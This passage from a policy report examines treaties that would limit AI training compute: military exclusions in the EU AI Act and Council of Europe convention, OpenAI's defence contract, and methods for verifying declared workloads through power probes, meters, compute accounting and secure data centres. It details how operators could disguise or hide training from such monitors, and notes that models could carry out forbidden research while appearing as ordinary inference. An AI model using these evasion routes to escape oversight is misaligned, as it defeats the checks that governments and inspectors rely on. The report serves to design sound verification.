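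Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction as an alternative. That would reduce the dependence on one team, but each extra laboratory would be another place from which a model could leak. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect wide membership in the moratorium but narrow access to the most advanced research. Brazil, for example, could give up large-scale AI development and have no scientists taking part in the research that continued.

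Their paper deliberately leaves aside whether governments would accept any of this. The United States and China would have to shut down their companies' most valuable projects and deny their armed forces models that only MAGIC could build. Proponents of a narrower treaty consider military limits too difficult a starting point.

### A treaty for civilian AI only

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes regulating civilian AI first and leaving military AI to a separate process. Under the proposal, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or individual training runs.

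The IAIO would develop minimum standards, each country's regulator would apply them to its own companies, and the IAIO would check whether the regulator was enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell them AI chips. The IAIO could make these trade bans a condition of certification, so a government that failed to enforce them would risk its own access to the market. Under most treaties, by contrast, punishing a violator depends on governments' political will. The model comes from civil aviation, shipping and the international bodies that combat money laundering.

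One version of the standards would require licences for models above about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The strict cap uses the same FLOP threshold, but here models above it could be trained under supervision. The carmaker could train its driving model with a licence from its own government. Foreign inspectors would not need to see its code, which should make the scheme more acceptable to countries with leading AI companies.

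Trager and colleagues give three reasons to begin with civilian AI. First, private companies do most of the advanced work. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. Second, international rules for civilian industries already exist and could serve as models. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would leave the public unprotected.

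They also expect civilian rules to influence armies indirectly. Armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and inspectors could test monitoring methods on companies before trying them on a ministry of defence.

These reasons are good if the aim is to prevent accidents with commercial products or misuse by criminals, but much weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a government could continue the work itself. Trager and colleagues recognise that military competition can be harsher than competition between companies, and that countries that are behind may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. They call military regulation urgent and want it to proceed alongside civilian regulation. The risk is that governments will sign the civilian treaty and not go on to regulate military AI.

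The boundary of the scheme is also unclear. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. But they also say the distinction depends on the context of use. If a company trains a general-purpose model for the public and later supplies it to an army, the model is civilian by the first test and military by the second.

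The IAIO remains a proposal. Harack (2024) was still proposing it the following March in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, and no government appears to have taken steps to create it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Existing AI agreements leave out the armed forces, although none of them limits compute. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which negotiators had agreed by March, has two relevant exclusions.

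Under Article 3(2), a member "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government may therefore choose whether to apply the rules to its security services. The article includes an understanding that those activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

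Article 3(4) has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The draft explanatory report attributes this wording to the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept elsewhere.

The explanatory report adds that if an intelligence agency and a welfare office use the same dual-use software, the Convention still covers the welfare office's use. But Article 3(3) excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. A training run, even at a civilian company, would usually fall outside the Convention until the developer released the model, so the text would be a poor template for a limit on training.

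The Convention has been signed, but it takes effect only about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It then binds only those that have ratified it. The European Commission (2025) has proposed a decision on the Convention to the EU's member governments, and the proposal repeats the security and defence exclusions.

### The EU AI Act

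The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the main exclusion in Article 2(3), which removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as anyone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both ministries and private contractors.

Despite the word "exclusively," the Act appears to exempt military use of a system that also has civilian uses. According to the copy of Recital 24 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, this part of the Act's explanatory preamble places military use of a civilian product outside the Act, whether or not the product is modified. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an airport and an army, it has to follow the Act for the airport, but the Act doesn't restrict how the army uses the software.

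The quoted exclusion refers to AI systems, but the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to general-purpose models. A company that offered such a model in Europe would apparently still have a developer's duties even if an army also used the model.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample. It left defence and national security out of its survey because the relevant rules are often unpublished, so researchers cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. A foreign government trying to assess a rival's military restraint would have the same difficulty.

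### What supporters and critics say about the exclusions

The EU's justification is mainly legal. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a provision of the EU's founding treaty and the special character of defence policy, and says public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) agrees that autonomous weapons need international rules rather than regional ones, and adds that the Act may still have some effect on defence.

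SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* criticizes the loopholes but describes such exemptions as politically necessary to satisfy many nations at once. This is plausible, but governments that obtained an exclusion might have signed without it. They had every reason to ask for one if they had to concede nothing in return.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that leaving purely military AI unregulated could greatly increase geopolitical risks, and recommends a separate European framework for it. Verfassungsblog warns that authorities may not know when the exclusion applies, because national security and public security are difficult to distinguish. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and warns that unclear limits could undermine the Convention's purpose.

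Civil-society groups prefer a conditional rule. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023), human rights treaties let governments restrict rights for national security only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The treaties do not exclude national security altogether. ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots later warned in ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoked national security.

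The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives a partial answer by noting that human rights law still applies to the excluded activities. That works reasonably well for surveillance, because courts and treaties already protect privacy. It would not work for compute, because no older body of law limits how many FLOP an army may use. A compute agreement that excluded armies would therefore leave their compute use without any legal limit.

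The legal argument is also circular in Europe. The AI Act leaves military AI to international law, but the Council of Europe's convention, itself part of international law, also excludes defence. A global compute agreement would be one of the few remaining ways to set a limit on military AI.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for use in classified settings. The company's own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), quotes parts of the contract.

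The Department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety procedures. OpenAI prohibits three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It provides the models only through the cloud, controls the safety filters, and keeps employees with security clearance involved. According to OpenAI, these arrangements let it verify independently that nobody uses the models for the prohibited purposes, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

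The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's stated rule. It forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". If no such requirement applied, that clause would not forbid the use. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the devices, which it does not provide. It also says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it.

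Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI announced new contract language against the domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. This made the contract stricter, but the two parties agreed on the change between themselves, and no foreign government had a say in it or could check the result.

The agreement shows why it is hard to exclude military AI from a compute treaty. OpenAI sells models to the public as well, and says that the Department does not receive versions without safety training. A general-purpose model can therefore serve both markets, and its training finishes before anyone knows how much of its use will be military. Suppose that a company trains such a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then offers it to the public and to a defence ministry. The proposals and existing laws would treat it in very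 different ways:

| | Status | The company's training run | The ministry's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Proposal | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Proposal | Prohibited outside MAGIC | Only models that MAGIC releases |
| Trager and colleagues | Proposal | Needs a national licence | Outside the scheme |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024; binds states that ratify it, once in force | Mostly outside until release | Outside |
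| EU AI Act | Law | Brings duties if the company offers the model in the EU | Outside |

A compute agreement could avoid part of the problem by classifying training runs by who carries them out. A company's run would then count as civilian, whoever used the model later. If the agreement classified runs by intended use instead, the company could call its run a defence project, train the model without restriction, and sell it to the public the following year. Rules on use could apply from the point of sale, but a limit on training would be useless by then.

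Classifying runs by developer still leaves the government free to train models itself. A military data centre with 10,000 H100s, working at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in under ten months. Officials could say the centre was for running OpenAI's models, and outsiders who could not enter it would struggle to prove otherwise. Nuclear safeguards have a comparable gap for submarine fuel.

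OpenAI's role suggests that classified work can coexist with some monitoring by a supplier. But the company's cleared staff work for an American business that has the Department as a customer, and they could not lawfully report secrets to Beijing. Monitoring how the Department uses OpenAI's models also would not reveal a separate training run on the Department's own chips. Unless inspectors were allowed limited access to military sites, an agreement that excluded the armed forces would at least need to cap the number of chips those forces could hold. None of the texts that exclude the armed forces contains such a cap.

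## Telling permitted computing from forbidden computing

Inspectors could enforce a cap on an army's chips by counting them, but to monitor an exemption they must also know what the chips are being used for. If a data centre may only run existing models, inspectors must check that it isn't training new ones. If a carmaker may carry out one large training run, they must check that the run has the declared size and uses the declared code. If the permission covers only driving software, they must also check that the finished model does little besides drive and that nobody later adapts it to do more.

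Electricity use, network traffic and stored files can show what a machine did last month. Checking what someone will do with a model next year is harder because there is no record of it yet.

### Counting and sealing chips

All the other methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI write that inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to catch anyone removing chips.

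Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that inspections could become less frequent after the first visit. On that visit, inspectors would compare the building, wiring and machines with the declared design. Seals and sensors would then reveal tampering, and inspectors would return when the operator replaced equipment, when another government raised a suspicion, or at random. The operator would give up few secrets, because a seal on a cabinet reveals nothing about the computation inside.

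Chips might also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in several places, and the delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

Counting a site's chips shows the most computing it can do. The carmaker's 2,000 H100s can perform at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day at 16-bit precision, so they would need at least about six days to reach MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The count doesn't show whether the chips were used for training or for answering customers during that time. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would use on-site inspectors, but only four would add devices on or near the chips to check what the chips are doing.

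### Telling inference from training

Training repeats a cycle that inference lacks. The model processes some examples, the chip calculates how each parameter should change, and an "optimiser update" then applies those changes. During the update the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so it briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

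Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise without first showing it examples of that disguise. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at the optimiser update, which raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator who used one would need more chips or more time, and inspectors would have longer to notice.

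The probe requires access to every chip it monitors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, avoided this by using the sensors already built into NVIDIA chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. They identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, although accuracy fell as low as 43 per cent when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. About 3 per cent of other work was mistaken for training. At that rate, 60 of the carmaker's 2,000 chips could be wrongly suspected. A bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads the sensors and could send inspectors false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that tamper-proof hardware protects the readings, but no such protection is in place yet.

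Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. Kimpson (2026) tested this on an H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November. He recorded the chip's supply current while it did its declared work, either running a small language model or sitting idle, and then monitored it for departures from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

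An alarm from this monitor means that a program is undeclared, but not necessarily that it is training, since the monitor reacted just as strongly to ordinary scientific computing. That would be acceptable under an exemption that required the operator to declare everything, because an undeclared physics simulation would also break the terms. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the operator had cheated or only forgotten to report a new program.

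The monitor also depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and then fail to raise an alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recording and later run some known training to test the alarm. That test can mislead, because a monitor that learned from recordings that included secret training may detect obvious training but miss training that more closely resembles the declared work. The recordings must also cover several days. In one check, a reference made on a single day caused false alarms for 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

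Both probe experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A commercial data centre might run hundreds of models under constantly changing demand, and inspectors would need recordings of all of them.

A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the method over short periods, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent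 of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

These results suggest that hiding a long training run from a meter would be expensive, but nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data centre. Because the meter detects only the rhythm, other work with the same rhythm would also set it off.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Training a model on many chips requires moving huge quantities of intermediate results between them, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. The groups could answer users efficiently but would be inefficient at training a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's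 code. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the CTB the power to limit connections in this way.

A group of 128 H100s can still train a model on its own. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would reach MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and the Strict Threshold in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer but would also be worse at running large models. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so a limit that works today may need tightening. The method also can't help with the carmaker's exemption, because the carmaker needs its chips to train together.

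### Checking the size and code of a training run

The carmaker has permission to train, so inspectors gain little by detecting that it is training. They need to know whether the run is the approved one and whether the same machines are doing anything else.

A power meter seems a natural way to measure the amount of computing, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the total energy into three parts:

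total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use. The energy per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the chip's settings, which the operator controls. Suppose an honest operation could use 4 to 5 units of energy. Inspectors who know of 100 declared operations must then accept a total of up to 500 units. If the declared operations used only 400, the operator could run 25 hidden operations at 4 units each without exceeding that total. Uncertainty about the energy used by cooling and idle machines could leave room for more, but the time left on the machines limits how much hidden work can fit.

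Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips that a meter might not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machines' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic than the declared work. Operators may be unable to reach this worst-case bound, but one schedule the researchers tested hid 41 per cent. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9 per cent.

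If the 5.9 per cent uncertainty held for the carmaker's H100s, it would come to about 10^22 FLOP a day and add up to the Strict Threshold in about 100 days. A meter alone therefore can't show that a large data centre stayed within its permission.

Inspectors could combine it with a record of what every chip did, called compute accounting. The operator lists its work, inspectors check the list, and the operator then shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. Over 90 days, the carmaker's 2,000 chips provide 180,000 chip-days, of which the approved run uses about 117,000. At the same speed, the other 63,000 would be enough for 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors can't ignore them. The carmaker must account for all but about 13 per cent of the quarter's chip-days to rule out a second run above the Strict Threshold, and all but 0.13 per cent to rule out one above the Monitored Threshold.

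Inspectors also need to know that the list is true. The operator could make a cryptographic commitment to each file of code, data or results. A program turns the file into a short string, called a hash, which doesn't reveal the contents but changes completely if anyone alters them. The operator signs the hash and gives it to the inspectors. If they later ask for the file, they can run the same program on it and compare the hashes. A match proves that the file has not changed since the operator made the commitment, but not that the original was true.

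Inspectors check a carmaker's declared training run by repeating samples of it. The carmaker saves copies of its unfinished model throughout training. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, runs the declared code and data from the earlier one, and checks whether the result matches the later one. A match is strong evidence that this part of the training happened as declared. Inspectors need to repeat only a fraction of the run because the carmaker can't predict which parts they will choose.

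Re-running declared work to check it has several weaknesses. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem. A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place but does not rule out other work on the same chips, so inspectors still need the accounting.

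Another design would record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all the traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator an identical copy of what the inspectors receive, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving. The operator stores the original data and must produce any records the inspectors select for examination in a secure facility.

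If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of detection, however many records there are. If one in a million is false, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a long deception, which involves more false records, than a brief one.

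Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but would not stop the work itself. It also requires physical security to ensure that no other connection exists.

On-chip mechanisms could give inspectors more direct evidence. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data during a calculation and can produce a signed statement of which code ran. In principle, an inspector could compare that statement with the approved code without seeing the data. But the inspector must trust the chip, and a Chinese inspector in the carmaker's data centre would have to trust an American design. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced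 chip without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. That processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, and so easier for both sides to inspect.

### The mutually verified data centre

Harack and colleagues combine several of these methods in a system meant to satisfy both the inspectors, who want to see everything, and the operator, who wants to show them nothing. It depends on a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country, which both sides help to build and guard. For the carmaker it would work roughly like this:

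1. Both sides inspect the carmaker's data centre and the neutral one, and then monitor both for changes to the hardware.
2. Gateways or sealed connections control all the data entering or leaving either building.
3. During training, the carmaker's machines produce commitments to the code, data and results. Inspectors receive the commitments, and the carmaker keeps the files.
4. The carmaker later sends encrypted files to the neutral data centre, where computers check them against the commitments.
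5. The inspectors' tests run on the files there. Both sides learn the results, and the computers then erase the files.

The commitments in step 3 could come from confidential computing or from devices on the network. Using both would force a cheater to defeat two separate systems.

Inspectors could keep some test questions secret so that the carmaker couldn't prepare for them. A badly designed test could reveal the carmaker's data through the results, so both sides would examine the testing software in advance.

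If software can't settle a question, Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors see selected files and report only yes or no. The assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept restrictions on later jobs. In an extreme case they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable.

Security is the greatest obstacle. According to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and a building that held rivals' secrets would be an obvious target. The host country could also seize it. Each side might want to be able to wipe the machines in an emergency, but this would also let it disrupt a test it expected to fail.

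The system can check only rules that a computer can apply to files. It also works less well for AI systems that use the internet as they run, because much of their activity happens elsewhere.

### Why purpose is harder to check than quantity

Even if all of this worked, and inspectors knew that the carmaker had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the approved code and data, they would still need to know what the model could do. Scher and Thiergart distinguish the problem of making sure that inspectors test the right model, which confidential computing could help solve, from the problem of designing good tests. They consider the science of such tests immature. A test can show that a model is able to break into computers, but if it finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

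The training data is often better evidence than test results, which can miss capabilities. A model trained only on medical scans is unlikely to be able to write software. Inspectors could check the data against its commitments and look for anything out of place. This is less useful for a driving model trained on language to follow spoken instructions, since its data would legitimately include a lot of text.

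Even an accurate test result can go out of date, because anyone with a copy of the model can train it further, usually with far less compute than the original run. MIRI would cap such training at 10^23 FLOP. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could do that much in about ten weeks, and its draft would not require so few chips to be declared. Close monitoring of the carmaker's data centre would not help if someone adapted a stolen copy in an office.

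It therefore matters where the finished model goes. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre and monitoring its use there. The hospitals could send in scans and receive diagnoses under this arrangement, as long as they trusted the monitors with patient data. The carmaker probably couldn't accept it, because a car can't depend on a remote connection to brake, so the model would have to be in every car it sold. Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about regulating AI in mobile devices used for sensitive purposes, especially weapons, even after years of preparation.

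Permission to run existing models has a similar weakness, because it is based on the assumption that inference is harmless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a sufficiently capable model can itself carry out the AI research an agreement forbids. A data centre might then comply with every limit on training while its models designed better training methods, and power measurements would correctly show that it was running inference.

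To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor users' requests and the models' outputs, probably with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Users could disguise their requests, much as they already get around the safety filters on chatbots. Because inference needs few chips, monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. Millions of people's ordinary conversations would then pass through a treaty inspection system. Many governments would refuse this kind of monitoring even if they would accept a power meter.

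Baker and colleagues argue more generally that even if inspectors prove that a run stayed below a limit or that a model scored below some mark on a test, someone still has to show that the limit or mark prevents the harm, because an operator can honestly obey a rule that doesn't prevent it.

### When the methods could be ready

Three studies written in 2024 and 2025 estimated how soon governments could use these methods. The table compares their estimates with the 2026 trials.

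| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, counting and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | What the chips do; hidden chips | Available now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Depends on staff being willing to talk | Among the soonest available, according to Baker and colleagues |
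| Bandwidth limits | That chips can't efficiently train together | Smaller runs; improved methods | Minor changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Power probes and meters | Probable training or undeclared work | The exact amount and purpose | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Devices outside the chip, such as network gateways | What entered and left | Hidden work whose results stay inside | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
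| Secure processors added to existing chips | That a chip did its declared work | Physical attacks | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| New mechanisms built into chips | Which code and data a chip used | Trust in the manufacturer | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Tests of finished models | Some of a model's abilities | Abilities the tests miss; later changes | Immature, according to Scher and Thiergart |

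The studies largely agree that verification needs more work. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that greater access for inspectors can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features built into chips, two use external devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

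These estimates all assume that governments or other funders will pay for the work, so they are not forecasts that the technology will exist by 2030. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult against a determined state. The 2026 results on single chips are better than that suggests, although none of the trials faced an adversary with a state's resources. The results on measuring hidden compute are worse, because even in the best case a large run could still be hidden.

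### Which exemptions inspectors could monitor

If an agreement allows a declared building to run existing models, inspectors could probably use current methods to check that it isn't also used for large-scale training. They could count the chips, seal the machines, limit the connections between them and watch for signs of training. They could not tell whether the permitted models were doing AI research, so this exemption becomes riskier as the models improve.

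An exempt training run is harder to check, and how well inspectors can check it depends on how much the applicant will reveal. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could read the carmaker's code, examine its data and stay in the building during the run. That would catch many mistakes and ordinary frauds without new technology. It would be less reliable if the carmaker's own government were helping it cheat, and it would expose trade secrets. Governments would need trusted devices for recording the work and a neutral place to check it to get strong evidence without exposing those secrets, and neither exists.

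Exemptions that depend on how people later use a model rely mainly on trust. This is true of a driving model once it is in customers' cars, and of a general-purpose model trained for safety research if a copy leaves the laboratory. An approval body could require a hospital to keep its model in a monitored data centre, and could withdraw the model if the hospital broke the terms. It couldn't require this of a carmaker, whose model has to run in customers' cars, so it would have to decide before training began whether the driving model would still be acceptable if someone misused it.

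## Exemptions by purpose in the chemical, biological and nuclear test treaties

Treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear explosions include exemptions that rest on a government's promise about purpose, such as keeping nerve agents only for testing gas masks. A carmaker that promises to use a large model only for driving is in much the same position. The treaties differ in what they measured and who could check, so their record gives some idea of when an exemption by purpose works.

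### The purpose rule for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and has 193 members, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its owner's intended use. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and holds types and quantities that fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement.

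A tank of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks, but becomes a chemical weapon if an army plans to release it over a town. The rule also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a then-unlisted nerve agent of the Novichok family. Using it as a poison already broke the convention, although nobody had a duty to declare it. Members responded by changing the lists for the first time. They added three families of chemicals and one single chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

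Intent is hard to prove, so the test of types and quantities matters. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that this objective test protects against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a defence ministry could say that it keeps sarin to check gas masks, but it would struggle to explain why it needs 50 tonnes for that purpose.

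### Quantity limits on the most dangerous chemicals

The convention sets quantity limits for chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest of its three lists, but not for most others. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019), a background paper for a UN conference, describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having little or no peaceful use and as having been developed or used by states mainly as weapons. Sarin and sulphur mustard are examples. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities.

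The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a country to have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The list doesn't include law enforcement, so police can't use these chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year.

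Within the national ceiling, the rules depend on where the chemical is made:

| Place of production | Purpose | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national ceiling of one tonne | Both |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Both |
| Further facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Both |
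| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | Neither |

The treaty also limits the equipment in the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. A government that wanted an arsenal would have to build a different plant, which would take time and give others a chance to notice.

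The country approves each facility, and the OPCW has no power under these rules to refuse one. The country must send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before a new facility starts work, and give the same notice of changes. The description of the single small-scale facility includes an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. Every year the country reports what each declared facility made and used. It also reports what it expects to make in the coming year, at least 90 days before that year begins. A new facility can't open until the country and the OPCW have agreed on detailed inspection procedures.

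Inspectors visit the declared facilities and may monitor them with on-site instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the country has reported its quantities correctly and stayed under a tonne. At the other declared facilities, they must also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical or made an undeclared one.

This exemption seems to work on a small scale. At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries, and its inspectors had visited 11 of them that year. They recorded no "uncertainties" in the year's 200 industrial inspections, although 11 inspections left issues needing further attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the United States, China and Iran among the 24 countries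 that declared planned production for 2026. Rival states therefore use this exemption openly and accept inspectors at the sites.

Russia, which Britain blames for the Salisbury attack, is not on that list. Inspecting declared sites reveals nothing about undeclared ones, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare anything. An attempt to kill one man takes much less than that. The one-tonne ceiling was meant to prevent arsenals like those that eight countries declared to the OPCW, which totalled 72,304 tonnes, rather than individual poisonings.

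Record-keeping is much worse for chemicals with a large civilian trade. Countries reported 29 international transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, for 2023, and both sender and receiver reported 28 of them. Of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to require a declaration, 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Many of these are probably clerical errors, since thousands of companies and customs offices supply the figures, but a real diversion would be hard to spot among them. The trade in AI chips resembles this commercial trade far more than it resembles the small trade in Schedule 1 chemicals.

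### Weapons plants converted to peaceful use

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons plants, but Article V, as reproduced by Lewik, let a government ask to convert a plant to peaceful use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, decided each case on the recommendation of the smaller Executive Council.

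The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the procedure. The government had to justify its request, describe what the plant would make, and list which equipment it would keep and which it would destroy. Inspectors then visited within 90 days, and the Director-General reported to every member. If any member objected, the governments concerned had up to 90 days to look for a compromise before the Conference decided. If consensus failed, the Conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no country had the kind of veto that the United States and China would have under MIRI's draft.

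As a condition of approval, the owner had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any feature that distinguished the buildings from an ordinary chemical works. The converted plant could not make or use any Schedule 1 or 2 chemical, and could make other highly toxic chemicals only if the Council found no risk. For ten years after the Director-General certified the conversion, inspectors could enter any part of the plant at any time, watch any activity and take samples. The Council then decided how much monitoring to continue.

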